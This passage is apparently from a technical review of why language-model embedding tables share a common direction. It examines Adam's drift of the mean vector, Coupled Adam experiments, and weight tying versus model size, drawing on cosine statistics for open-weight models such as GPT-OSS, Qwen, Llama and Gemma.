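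They take this as a sign that training holds frequent tokens in place, but the distance also depends on how long the rows are. They cite earlier work in which frequent tokens have shorter rows, which would tend to move less. In Quemy's audit, however, the frequent tokens of Pythia-12B have longer rows. The measure also cannot distinguish a row that jitters around a fixed point from one that moves steadily in one direction. If the rows of rare tokens all moved steadily the same way, they would build up a shared direction, while random jitter would largely cancel in the mean vector. The result therefore shows that frequency affects how rows move, but not whether that movement makes the table anisotropic.

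## The optimiser and weight tying as causes

The mean vector of an unembedding table stays at its initial value under plain gradient descent, but Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk argue that it drifts under Adam. Because the drift starts on the output side of a model, it should reach the embedding table only in models with weight tying, which use the same matrix for both tables.

### How Adam moves the mean

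For each entry of a table, Adam keeps two running averages of the gradient g:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The first moment m records the recent direction of the gradient, and the second moment v records its recent squared size. At every training step Adam changes the entry by

−η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

Here η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. Dividing by √v̂ makes the steps for an entry whose gradients are always small about as large as those for an entry whose gradients are large.

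In the earlier example of four tokens, gradient descent moves the rows by +0.4h, −0.3h, −0.09h and −0.01h. On Adam's first step, m̂ equals the gradient g and √v̂ equals |g|, so every entry moves by η (ignoring ε). The correct token's row moves one way and the other three move the same distance the other way, so the mean vector shifts by η/2 in every coordinate, away from h.

Later steps depend on each row's history, which in turn depends on token frequency. The squared gradient of a row is (1 − p)²h² when its token is correct and p²h² when it is not, where p is the token's predicted probability. In checkpoints of their own models, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the average of (1 − p)² over correct positions does not vary with token frequency, while the average of p² over the other positions grows in proportion to it. A token's correct positions are as common as the token, so both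 contributions to the second moment are proportional to frequency. A direct fit against frequency explained 85% of the variation in the second moment. *Ember* (2026), a paper on a low-memory optimizer for token tables, reports a correlation of 0.976 between a row's gradient energy and its token's frequency.

Adam divides each update by the square root of the gradient's second moment, so the same gradient moves the row of a token that appears once in a million tokens about 100 times as far as the row of one that appears once in a hundred. This magnifies the many small pushes on rare rows and shrinks the pulls on common rows that would have balanced them.

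An exact formula for the result comes from Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*. In each coordinate, one step changes the mean of an unembedding table by

−η × (covariance, across tokens, of the scaling factor and m),

where the scaling factor is what Adam multiplies m by. Tokens that have not occurred recently have large scaling factors, and their momentum points along the average final vector, so the mean moves the opposite way. If the scaling factor is the same for all tokens, the covariance is zero and the mean stays put.

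Kar checked this by training a small classifier for 300 steps under each of twelve optimizers. The classifier had 512 classes, 128 of which never occurred. Plain and momentum gradient descent, Shampoo and Muon left the mean vector unchanged up to rounding error. Adam moved it by 0.66 and Adafactor by 0.53, from an estimated starting length of about 0.005. These sizes depend on the learning rates chosen, so only the difference between zero and nonzero movement matters. Muon is now common for hidden layers, but its users usually keep AdamW (Adam with separate weight decay) for the output layer, so the unembedding table can still drift in a model trained with Muon.

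### Coupled Adam

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk propose Coupled Adam, a small change to Adam that applies only to the embedding table. It averages the second moments over all rows, separately for each coordinate, and uses that average for every row. The step size can still differ between coordinates but no longer between tokens, so the output embedding updates again sum to zero across tokens.

They trained pairs of models that differed only in this respect. The smaller models used the GPT-2 architecture, with 125, 355 or 760 million parameters, and were trained on 5, 10 or 20 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each of these configurations was run with three random seeds. The larger models used a Llama-like architecture, with 1.3 or 2.6 billion parameters, and were trained on the SlimPajama dataset with one seed. All the models used weight tying, with no weight decay on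 their embedding tables.

The table below shows some of the results, with standard Adam before the slash and Coupled Adam after it. Isotropy is the ratio that Mu and Viswanath proposed, where 1 means perfectly even.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative mean norm | Isotropy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 5B | 0.67 / 0.01 | 0.31 / 0.94 | 3.14 / 3.12 |
| 125M | 20B | 0.82 / 0.03 | 0.10 / 0.83 | 3.03 / 2.97 |
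| 760M | 5B | 0.63 / 0.01 | 0.43 / 0.97 | 2.85 / 2.86 |
| 760M | 20B | 0.73 / 0.01 | 0.28 / 0.94 | 2.68 / 2.65 |
| 1.3B | 26B | 0.45 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.96 | 2.433 / 2.448 |
| 1.3B | 105B | 0.43 / 0.09 | 0.40 / 0.82 | 2.278 / 2.277 |
| 2.6B | 52B | 0.40 / 0.06 | 0.51 / 0.86 | 2.257 / 2.273 |
| 2.6B | 210B | 0.41 / 0.14 | 0.34 / 0.65 | 2.131 / 2.129 |

The effect on the mean vector is large in every pair. This is among the cleanest causal results in the literature, because only the optimiser's treatment of one table changed. The cosines between row vectors also predicted human similarity ratings much better. The average correlation rose from 5 to 57 (out of 100) for the 125M model trained on 20 billion tokens, and from 54 to 67 for the largest model.

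Coupled Adam had the lower test loss in eight of the nine small configurations, and its advantage grew with the amount of data, reaching 0.03 to 0.06 at 20 billion tokens. In the two larger models, trained on about the amount of data considered efficient for their size, it did worse, by 0.015 and 0.016 in loss and by 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points in average accuracy on language tests. With four times the data, its loss was lower, but only by 0.001 and 0.002, in single runs. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suggest that Coupled Adam did worse at first in the larger models because their batches were five times as large, so the same amount of data gave fewer training steps.

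Coupled Adam's gains in loss may not come from its effect on the mean vector. The 125M model's table was even more isotropic when trained with momentum gradient descent than with Coupled Adam, yet its loss was worse at every dataset size (3.00 against 2.97 at 20 billion tokens). In Kar's small untied language model, trained on artificial data, Adam with β₂ = 0.95 gave rare tokens only about a fifteenth of their true frequency on average (estimated from the mean logarithm). The second moment of a token's row is largest just after the token occurs, which weakens the upward correction but not the later downward ones. Coupled Adam largely removed this bias and lowered the test loss from 3.603 to 3.499. AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that never lets the second moment fall, reached 3.500 although the mean still drifted. Because the output table was untied and had no weight decay, its mean could not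 affect the predictions, so the improvement must have another cause, most likely the better treatment of rare tokens.

It is unclear how far this carries over to large models. According to Kar's formula, the bias becomes large when a token occurs less than once per 1/(1 − β₂) steps, which is 20 steps here. In the small runs of Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, with about 100,000 tokens per batch, that threshold is an estimated one occurrence per 2 million tokens.

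The published results for Coupled Adam also leave out the raw pairwise cosine, so they don't show that it removes all similarity between rows. For the 125M model at 20 billion tokens, the correlation between row length and token frequency was −0.66 under standard Adam and +0.77 under Coupled Adam, so rare tokens tended to have long rows with standard Adam and short rows with Coupled Adam. The approximation that the cosine is about the square of the relative mean norm fails when length and direction are related. Under Coupled Adam, the rows for rare tokens could therefore share a direction and barely move the mean, because they are short.

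Another experiment shows how much the choice of measure matters. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk lengthened the optimiser's steps by dividing the shared second moment by powers of 2 up to 32. With the longest steps, the 125M model trained on 20 billion tokens had a mean-vector norm of 1.32, the same as the 355M model trained with standard Adam on the same data. But the relative mean norm was 0.06 for the 125M model and 0.82 for the 355M model, because their embedding rows were an estimated 22 and 1.6 long. Yet the 125M model's isotropy ratio was lower, at 0.01 against 0.25, because that ratio also depends on scale.

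### What a tied table looks like

The output gradients can move the mean because of Adam. Whether this shows up in a tied embedding table depends on how strongly those gradients shape the table, which Lopardo and colleagues studied. They compared tied models with untied relatives: OLMo-1B from February 2024 (tied) with its July 2024 successor (untied), and GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) with Pythia-2.8B (untied).

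The directions that carry particular meanings differ arbitrarily between two separately trained models, so directly comparing rows of their embedding tables gives cosines near zero. Lopardo and colleagues therefore fitted a map from one table to the other, either a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles, or an unrestricted linear map. They then averaged the cosine between each token's mapped row and its row in the target table.

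| Map onto the tied table | OLMo-1B, rotation | OLMo-1B, linear | GPT-Neo and Pythia, rotation | GPT-Neo and Pythia, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the untied unembedding table | 0.669 | 0.719 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| From the untied embedding table | 0.420 | 0.525 | 0.376 | 0.507 |

The tied table resembles the unembedding table more in all four comparisons. The absolute values are harder to interpret, because a linear map has so many free parameters that fitting one between two random tables of 50,000 rows and 2,560 columns would already give an estimated 0.23. If both tables have a strong mean vector, the map can also raise the similarity by aligning the two means, which gives every token a positive cosine even if nothing about individual tokens matches. Lopardo and colleagues don't describe centring the tables before the fit, so some of the extra similarity may come from the shift that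 Adam produces.

In a comparison that depends less on the mean, they counted how many of each token's ten nearest neighbours are the same in two tables. The tied OLMo-1B table shares 73% of these neighbours with the untied unembedding table and 50% with the untied embedding table. For Qwen3, comparing the tied 4B model with the untied 8B model, the figures are 71% and 37%. For GPT-Neo and Pythia they are only 41% and 37%, so the effect there is weak.

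The proposed explanation is that output gradients dominate early in training, making up about 70% of the gradient norm in a tied OLMo-1B. Untied models show the same imbalance, with unembedding rows turning further from their initial directions than embedding rows. In the untied OLMo-1B at step 20,000, the average cosine between a row and its starting value was 0.56 for the unembedding table and 0.87 for the embedding table. In the 7B model at step 50,000, the figures were 0.38 and 0.75.

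Lopardo and colleagues tested the cause by training the tied OLMo-1B again with the input gradients multiplied by 5. After 10,000 steps, the tied table's similarity to the untied embedding table had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the untied unembedding table had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the expected direction, but they are tiny and come from single runs. Perplexity on WikiText-2 worsened from 35.71 to 36.64, and results on other tests did not consistently improve.

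The small size of the effect is a problem for the explanation. If input gradients make up 30% of the total norm, multiplying them by 5 should raise their share to roughly 68%, assuming the other gradients stay fixed. The table still looked much more like an output table, so the ratio of the norms probably doesn't determine the result. The number of rows each gradient touches is a better candidate. A rare token's input gradient is zero at almost every step, so multiplying it by 5 usually has no effect, and Adam then magnifies the small output gradients that remain.

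### What follows for the mean and the cosine

In a tied table the momentum of each row is the sum of an output part and an input part. The output parts sum to zero over the vocabulary, so one step changes the mean in each coordinate by

−η × [covariance of scaling and output momentum + average of (scaling × input momentum)].

The covariance term pushes the mean steadily away from the average final vector, while the input term can push it in either direction. If Lopardo and colleagues are right that output gradients dominate, the covariance term should outweigh the input term and the mean should grow.

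If the mean vector has grown to length M and each row differs from it by an unrelated part of length r, the relative mean norm is M/√(M² + r²) and the average cosine is M²/(M² + r²). With r = 1, doubling M from 1 to 2 raises the cosine from 0.5 to 0.8, and doubling M again raises it only to 0.94. A long training run could therefore keep lengthening the mean vector after the cosine has nearly stopped rising.

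| Table | Gradients it receives | Mean vector under Adam | Raw pairwise cosine under Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied embedding table | Output and input | Long | High |
| Untied unembedding table | Output only | Long | High |
| Untied embedding table | Input only | Short | Near zero |

The prediction for the untied embedding table is only a default, because the input gradients could still create a common component if one helps the first layers. Width does not appear in the formulas, so by this reasoning a large tied model should drift as much as a small one with the same learning rate, β₂ and number of steps.

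The optimiser's settings strongly affected the average score over the vocabulary in Kar's untied language model. This score is the dot product of the final vector with the mean vector, plus an average bias. It ended at −46.8 with β₂ = 0.95 and at −8.5 with β₂ = 0.999. With weight decay, the β₂ = 0.95 score ended at −16.0.

### Tests with matched training runs

The best-supported prediction is that standard Adam lengthens the mean vector of a tied table, because the Coupled Adam experiments changed only the optimiser. Some drift remained under Coupled Adam, with a relative mean norm of 0.14 in the largest model. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that the input gradients cause it, which fits the formula above, but their study had no untied models for comparison. Rounding could also contribute, since Kar mentions that low-precision arithmetic can stop output gradients from summing to zero,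 and the Coupled Adam runs used 16-bit numbers.

Other experiments changed the optimiser or the unembedding table in untied models. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates. In the untied runs, the mean-vector norm of the ordinary unembedding tables became large at high learning rates. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, used momentum gradient descent for the unembedding table and AdamW for everything else. In their 404-million-parameter models, trained on 96 billion tokens, the scores stayed nearly flat with this setup. With AdamW throughout, the scores grew late in training, and grew more at higher learning rates. The study measured the size of the scores, not the mean vector, so this is indirect support.

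These experiments also show that shifting an untied unembedding table is harmless only in exact arithmetic. A long mean vector makes all scores large, and 16-bit numbers store large values with less precision. In an example from Stollenwerk and colleagues, one score is 128.5 and ten are 128, and rounding the first to 128 lowers its probability from 0.142 to 0.091. Chen and colleagues found that such errors grew by orders of magnitude before some runs broke down, and that computing the scores in 32-bit numbers prevented the breakdowns.

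One study has directly tested how weight tying affects cosine similarity. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained small OLMo-style models with and without tying and measured the average pairwise cosine similarity of the unembedding table.

| Parameters outside the embedding tables | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| 4M | 0.87 | 0.91 |
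| 28M | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 75M | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Tying lowered the cosine of this table by 0.04 to 0.10. This is expected if the output gradients produce the shared direction by themselves and the input gradients of a tied model slightly counteract it. The drop also rules out the simple explanation that tying creates the shared direction. In the Adam account, tying only makes the embedding table share that direction.

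The cosine of the embedding table has not been reported for the same untied models. Kulkarni and colleagues measured only the output side. Stollenwerk and colleagues trained matched tied and untied models at five sizes, but they plot the mean-vector norm only for the output tables of the untied models. So the evidence for the most important prediction about embedding tables, that their cosine is high when tied and low when untied, comes from comparing finished models.

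At step 20,000 of OLMo's training, the embedding rows still have an average cosine of 0.87 with their starting values. If they started in random directions, their average cosine with one another at that step can be at most about 1 − 0.87², or 0.24. The corresponding bound for the unembedding table is 0.69. Both bounds are estimates. The embedding bound rules out the very high cosines of some tied tables, but not a moderate shared direction.

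### The rival explanation: model size

Developers mostly tie small models, where tying saves the largest share of parameters. In the untied Pythia family, the embedding and unembedding tables hold 73% of all parameters at 70M, according to Lopardo and colleagues, and 9% at 2.8B. Comparisons of published models therefore mostly set small tied models against large untied ones, so an effect of size can be mistaken for an effect of tying.

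Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, surveyed dozens of open models and found that those with high cosines are nearly all tied, but also generally narrower, with exceptions both ways. The survey's measure makes the effects of tying and width slightly harder to separate, because it adds two standard deviations to the average cosine, and cosines between random rows vary more in narrower tables. A random table of width 768 would score 0.07, and one of width 4,096 would score 0.03. This can't account for the highest values, which are above 0.2, but it makes narrow tables look more anisotropic.

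Larger models tend to have a lower cosine similarity even when tying is held fixed. In the models of Kulkarni and colleagues, going from 4M to 75M parameters lowered the cosine by 0.31 with tying and 0.25 without it, while tying itself made a much smaller difference. The tied models of Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk show a similar pattern under standard Adam, with a relative mean norm of 0.82 at 125M parameters and 0.41 at 2.6B.

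Models of different sizes also differ in other ways, though. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk used a learning rate of 0.0006 for their 125M model and 0.00016 for their 2.6B model, following the usual practice of training larger models with smaller steps. Adam's drift per step is proportional to the learning rate, so part of the apparent effect of size may come from step length. The larger models in that study also had a different architecture, dataset and batch size. Kulkarni and colleagues found that batch size and weight decay also strongly affect how evenly the unembedding table uses its dimensions.

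Lopardo and colleagues' pairs of tied and untied models differ in how well they control for size and training data. GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B are close in size and were trained on the same dataset, while the two OLMo-1B models match in size but were trained on different versions of their dataset. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B differ in size, which Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge as a confound. Size does not fully explain anisotropy, though. The most extreme embedding table in Guha's survey, with a score close to 1, belongs to Gemma 7B, a tied model larger than most of the untied models for which matched comparisons exist.

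## The tables of modern open-weight models compared

Two surveys from 2026 provide most of the numbers for comparing the tied and untied tables of finished models. *Kronecker Embeddings* gives the mean-vector norm and the raw pairwise cosine for six models, and Guha gives one combined figure for each of 45 models.

### Six embedding tables

*Kronecker Embeddings* downloaded only the files that hold each model's embedding table, so its figures for untied models cover only the input embeddings. In the table below, width is the number of entries in each embedding vector, and the entry for whether GPT-OSS-120B ties its embeddings has been corrected.

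| Model | Rows | Width | Tied | Training tokens | Mean-vector norm | Raw pairwise cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 201,088 | 2,880 | No (listed as tied) | about 10 trillion | 21.99 | 0.05 |
| SmolLM2-135M (Hugging Face) | 49,152 | 576 | Yes | 2 trillion | 2.18 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Meta) | 128,256 | 2,048 | Yes | up to 9 trillion | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-3-1B (Google) | 262,144 | 1,152 | Yes | 2 trillion | 0.26 | 0.06 |
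| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 129,280 | 7,168 | No | 14.8 trillion | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 151,936 | 5,120 | No | about 36 trillion | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The norms are those of the tables as released, not of centred ones.

GPT-OSS-120B's mean vector is ten times as long as SmolLM2's and 63 to 116 times as long as those of the other four models. The paper describes this as roughly 60 times more anisotropy than the next model, excluding SmolLM2. By pairwise cosine similarity, GPT-OSS-120B ranks fourth, because its individual embedding vectors are also very long.

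*Kronecker Embeddings* suggests that SmolLM2's high cosine reflects a small model with limited training, whose table does not yet distinguish tokens well. Limited training is an unlikely cause, because a table starts with random rows whose average cosine is about zero. A barely trained table should therefore have a low cosine. Gemma-3-1B was also trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to the paper, and has a cosine of 0.06. In the tied 125M models of Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, more training data made the shared direction stronger. SmolLM2's small size remains a possible cause.

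The training figure for GPT-OSS-120B is also doubtful. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives only "trillions of tokens" and 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, and by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, that is enough computing for an estimated total on the order of 100 trillion tokens. The amount of training is therefore a poor basis for explaining why this model stands out.

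The three tied tables have the highest cosines (0.45, 0.13 and 0.06), followed by the three untied ones (0.05, 0.02 and 0.01). The tying explanation predicts this order, but the gap between 0.06 and 0.05 is tiny, and the tied models are also the three smallest, so these six models can't separate the effect of tying from that of model size.

### GPT-OSS-120B has two separate tables

*Kronecker Embeddings* tentatively attributes the long mean vector of GPT-OSS-120B to weight tying, a large vocabulary and long training, which together would pull all rows towards a common output direction. However, the model does not tie its embedding and output weights. The configuration class for the GPT-OSS models in the Transformers library (Hugging Face, 2025) sets weight tying to false, with 201,088 rows and a width of 2,880. A configuration file on Hugging Face for the version with 128 experts, which is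 the 120B model, also sets tying to false and lists the embedding table and the output head as separate modules.

The parameter counts are consistent with this. One table of that shape has 201,088 × 2,880 entries, or 579 million. OpenAI gives 1.16 billion parameters for "Embed + Unembed" in both the 20B and the 120B model, which is the size of two such tables.

The model card's count of active parameters is another check on whether the embedding and unembedding tables are separate. Each layer in both models has many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only four of them, so the count includes only those four. OpenAI also counts the unembedding table but not the embedding table. In the 20B model, four of 32 experts hold an eighth of the experts' 19.12 billion parameters, or 2.39 billion. Adding 0.64 billion for attention and 0.58 billion for one table gives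 3.61 billion, which matches the card. With a single shared table of 1.16 billion entries, the total would be 4.19 billion.

The table also looks untied. *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data* found about 936 rows with a length of only about 2, most of them for reserved tokens and bytes that never appear in normal text. The post attributes their shortness to weight decay acting on tokens that never occurred in training. In a tied table, the softmax would have given each of these rows a gradient at every step.

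Without tying, output gradients never reach this embedding table, so they cannot have pulled its rows together. The long mean vector needs another explanation.

### One number for 45 models

The figure that Guha reports is the average cosine μ plus two standard deviations σ:

ε = μ + 2σ.

Most pairs of tokens are unrelated, and their cosines form the bulk of the distribution. Cosines between related tokens such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats" form a tail on the right. The value ε marks roughly where the bulk ends, and Guha treats it as the amount of accidental similarity allowed between unrelated directions in a model. Guha calls the choice of two standard deviations a heuristic. ε is meant to estimate how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into a model's vectors, not to measure the shared direction alone.

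Of the 45 tables, 14 have an ε above 0.2 and 31 have an ε below 0.1. The highest value in the low group is 0.0996, for Llama 2 70B, and the lowest in the high group is 0.202, for Gemma 3 1B. Guha takes this gap as a sign that the two groups differ in kind. But an older model, RoBERTa-base, falls within the gap, with an ε of about 0.13 estimated from Luisto's figures (an average cosine of 0.023 with a standard deviation of 0.054).

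Rows that share a large common component can still be told apart, because that component leaves the differences between them intact. Guha, who reports average cosines of typically 0.1 to 0.9 in the high group, goes too far in arguing that such rows cannot serve as distinguishable directions. *Kronecker Embeddings* has evidence on this point. It centred each of its six tables, looked up the five nearest rows for each of 20 probe words such as "run" and "station", and counted how many of these neighbours were different words rather than the same word with different capitalisation, spacing or punctuation. The share was 0.64 in SmolLM2, which has the highest raw cosine of the six, 0.65 in DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has the lowest, and between 0.45 and 0.54 in the other four. In these tables, the strength of the shared direction had no visible bearing on which tokens were neighbours after centring.

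A high ε can come from a high average, a wide scatter, or both. The extreme case is Gemma 7B, with an ε of 0.999. Its rows might all point the same way, but a very different table could have a similar ε. If 45% of a table's rows pointed in exactly the same direction and every other row was at right angles to all the rest, about a fifth of all pairs would have a cosine of 1 and the others a cosine of 0. The average would be 0.2, the standard deviation 0.4 and ε about 1.0. An average of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.025 would give the same ε. Guha did not investigate the cause of Gemma 7B's high value but suspects something peculiar in its training or architecture.

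A low ε is much easier to interpret, because the cosines of a table of width d cannot scatter less than a certain amount. Scale every row to length 1, multiply each row by itself to get a d × d matrix, and average these matrices over the table. The squared entries of the result add up to the average squared cosine, which is μ² + σ². The mean direction contributes μ² to this sum. The variation of the rows around the mean totals 1 − μ, and it adds at least (1 − μ)²/d, the amount it would add if it were equal in all d directions. So σ is at least (1 − μ)/√d, and therefore

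μ ≤ (ε − 2/√d) / (1 − 2/√d).

For Llama 2 70B, with a width of 8,192, the formula gives an average cosine of at most 0.08. The limit is lower for every other model in the low group, so these tables have at most a weak shared direction. The formula gives no minimum average cosine for the high group.

### Where the two surveys overlap

Five models can be compared, although the DeepSeek versions differ. *Kronecker Embeddings* measured DeepSeek-V3-Base, while Guha measured the later R1 and V3.2-Exp. Those two have the same ε to five decimal places, so their embedding table has probably changed very little since pre-training. The last two columns are estimates, first the limit from the formula above and then the standard deviation that the two published numbers imply.

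| Model | Average cosine, *Kronecker Embeddings* | ε, Guha | Highest average that ε allows | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 | 0.282 | 0.25 | 0.076 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 0.230 | 0.20 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.06 | 0.202 | 0.15 | 0.071 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.02 | 0.073 | 0.046 | 0.026 |
| DeepSeek V3 series | 0.01 | 0.059 | 0.036 | 0.025 |

All five averages stay within their limits, and the two surveys rank the models in the same order, except that GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 1B are swapped. The numbers are compatible, but they are not a close check on each other because Guha does not list μ and σ separately.

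GPT-OSS-120B has an average cosine of only 0.05, and nearly four fifths of its ε comes from scatter in the pairwise cosines. Their implied standard deviation is 0.090, almost five times the 0.019 expected for random directions at this embedding width. The model is therefore in the high group mainly because some pairs of rows are much more similar than others, and less because all rows share a common direction.

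*What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data* describes a possible cluster of this kind. The longest rows in the table belong to common words and words typical of code and reasoning, but also to odd entries such as Abkhaz words and Chinese gambling phrases. These rows lie far from the mean vector, and their pairwise cosines are higher than average.

Gemma 3 1B has a similarly low average of 0.06. Its table is narrow, and random rows of that width would have an ε of 0.059. Both models' averages are below the 0.1 that Guha gives as the usual lower end for the group.

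### Families from small to large

Guha does not mark which of the 45 models have tied embeddings. Lopardo and colleagues give the rule for Qwen3. Qwen 2.5 follows a similar rule, with tied embeddings up to 3B and untied embeddings from 7B. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) lists the 8B and 70B Llama 3 models as untied and the smaller ones as tied. All Gemma models are tied. The table shows the families with several sizes or a notable value.

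| Family | Tied models | Untied models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B: 0.360; 1.5B: 0.260; 3B: 0.210 | 7B: 0.075; 14B: 0.053; 32B: 0.056; 72B: 0.061 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 0.252; 4B: 0.208 | 8B: 0.060; 32B: 0.073; 30B-A3B: 0.065; Next 80B: 0.074; 235B: 0.049; Coder 480B: 0.047 |
| Llama 2 | – | 7B: 0.065; 13B: 0.068; 70B: 0.100 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B: 0.282; 3B: 0.294 | 8B: 0.055; 70B: 0.044; 405B: 0.048 |
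| Gemma | 7B: 0.999 | – |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 0.351; 9B: 0.398; 27B: 0.090 | – |
| Gemma 3 | 270M: 0.416; 1B: 0.202; 12B: 0.086; 27B: 0.074 | – |
| GPT-OSS | – | 20B: 0.281; 120B: 0.230 |

The original Llama 3 8B, which the table leaves out, scores 0.059. The remaining untied models, which are TinyLlama and those from DeepSeek, Mistral, Microsoft (Phi), Zhipu (GLM), Moonshot (Kimi) and MiniMax, score between 0.055 and 0.076.

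In Qwen 2.5, ε falls steadily from 0.360 to 0.210 across the tied models, then drops to 0.075 at 7B, where tying stops. Width also grows at that step, from 2,048 to 3,584. Extrapolating the trend of the three tied models to the 7B model's width gives an estimated ε of 0.11 to 0.15, depending on the fitted curve. Much of the drop in this family could therefore be due to the greater width.

Qwen3 and Llama provide better evidence for an effect of tying. The two tied Qwen3 models differ in ε by only 0.04, although one is two and a half times as wide as the other. Their trend predicts about 0.19 for the untied 8B model, but the actual value is 0.060. In Llama 3.2, ε rises slightly from 1B to 3B, so a trend with width would not predict the value of 0.055 in the untied Llama 3.1 8B.

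Among untied models, size makes little difference. In Llama 2 the value grows with size, and in Llama 3.1 it moves up and down by about 0.01. Guha finds, however, that wider models in the low group tend to have a lower ε, and raises the possibility that large models favour stability over the number of directions they can hold. Part of this trend comes from width alone, because random rows also have a lower ε in wider tables (0.044 at width 2,048 and 0.022 at width 8,192).

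All eight Gemma models have tied embeddings, yet their ε values range from 0.074 to 0.999. Gemma 2 9B has an ε of 0.398 and Gemma 2 27B has 0.090, although the larger model is only 29% wider. Within each generation the largest model has the lowest ε, but Gemma 3 1B has a lower ε than Gemma 2 9B despite being less than a third as wide. A tied table can therefore have almost no shared direction, and neither tying nor width explains which Gemma tables do.

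The two GPT-OSS models are exceptions in the opposite direction, as the only untied models above 0.1. Their embedding tables have the same shape, so width and vocabulary size can't explain the difference between 0.281 and 0.230.

### Tables of equal width

Comparing tables of the same width removes width as a confounding factor, along with the part of ε that random directions would produce. Guha's list includes both tied and untied models at four widths.

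| Width | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | Llama 3.2 1B: 0.282; Qwen 2.5 3B: 0.210 | TinyLlama 1.1B: 0.063; Qwen3 30B-A3B: 0.065; Qwen3-Next 80B: 0.074 |
| 2,560 | Qwen3 4B: 0.208 | Phi-2: 0.055 |
| 3,072 | Llama 3.2 3B: 0.294; Gemma 7B: 0.999 | Phi-3 mini: 0.055; MiniMax M2: 0.076 |
| 3,584 | Gemma 2 9B: 0.398 | Qwen 2.5 7B: 0.075 |

At every one of these widths, each tied table scores at least 2.8 times as high as each untied table.

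TinyLlama and Llama 3.2 1B are the most instructive pair, because they also have about the same number of parameters. Their tying follows from their sizes. TinyLlama's 22 layers hold about 969 million parameters, and a table of 32,000 rows and 2,048 columns holds another 66 million. Two tables bring the total to 1.10 billion, the figure in the model's name, while one would give 1.03 billion. In Llama 3.2 1B, the table accounts for about 21% of all parameters, which fits one table of 263 million entries in a model of 1.24 billion. (The counts for both models are estimates from their published dimensions.)

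By the formula above, the average cosine in TinyLlama's table is at most 0.02. *Kronecker Embeddings* measured 0.13 for Llama 3.2 1B. So the two models differ in how strongly their embeddings share a direction, not only in scatter.

The pair still differs in vocabulary and training. Llama 3.2 1B has four times as many rows and many more rare tokens. It was also trained partly on the output scores of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, a method called distillation. Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen3 30B-A3B share a developer, a width and nearly the same vocabulary, but Qwen3 30B-A3B has ten times as many parameters and belongs to a later generation. Since the pairs have different weaknesses but all differ in the same direction, tying is the simplest explanation for the shared pattern.

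The same approach works for the whole list. Here is how many tables in each group have an ε above 0.2.

| Width | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 or less | 12 of 12 | 2 of 9 |
| 3,840 or more | 0 of 3 | 0 of 21 |

Width cannot explain the low ε of seven of the nine untied tables in the upper row, because those tables are narrow. Tying alone does not produce a high ε in the lower row. Tying and a narrow table together predict the group for every model except the two from GPT-OSS. The three wide tied tables are hard to interpret because they all come from Google, and a wide tied model from another developer might look different. Wide tables also usually belong to large models, so the lower row may reflect model size or the smaller training steps that often go with it.

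### What models of one family have in common

Two embedding tables can have very different average cosines even when the same pairs of tokens have relatively high cosines in both. Lee and colleagues took the same 20,000 tokens from every model in a family, computed the cosine between every pair of tokens, and correlated these cosines across models. They studied GPT-2 (four sizes), Llama 3 (1B to 70B) and Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B). Most pairs of models within GPT-2 and within Llama 3 correlated strongly, even though their widths differ. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 had a correlation near 1 with their base models.

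The correlation does not measure the strength of a shared direction. It stays the same if every cosine in one table rises by the same amount, which is roughly the effect of adding a common component to rows of similar length. Lee and colleagues also described each token as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours and compared the weights, which likewise do not change when the same vector is added to every row. Two models can therefore match closely on both tests and still have quite different average cosines.

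The unembedding tables of the untied Llama 3 models correlated strongly with the tables of the other models, but their embedding tables did not. So the single table of a small tied Llama resembles the unembedding tables of the larger Llama models, which agrees with what Lopardo and colleagues found in other models. Distillation may have strengthened the resemblance, because training a small model to reproduce a large one's scores could also align their output rows. But distillation is not needed to explain the correlation among the GPT-2 models, which are all tied.

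Guha found the same contrast within single models. In untied models, a token's embedding row and its unembedding row are mostly at right angles, and the two tables have visibly different cosine distributions. Tied tables have cosine distributions like those of unembedding tables.

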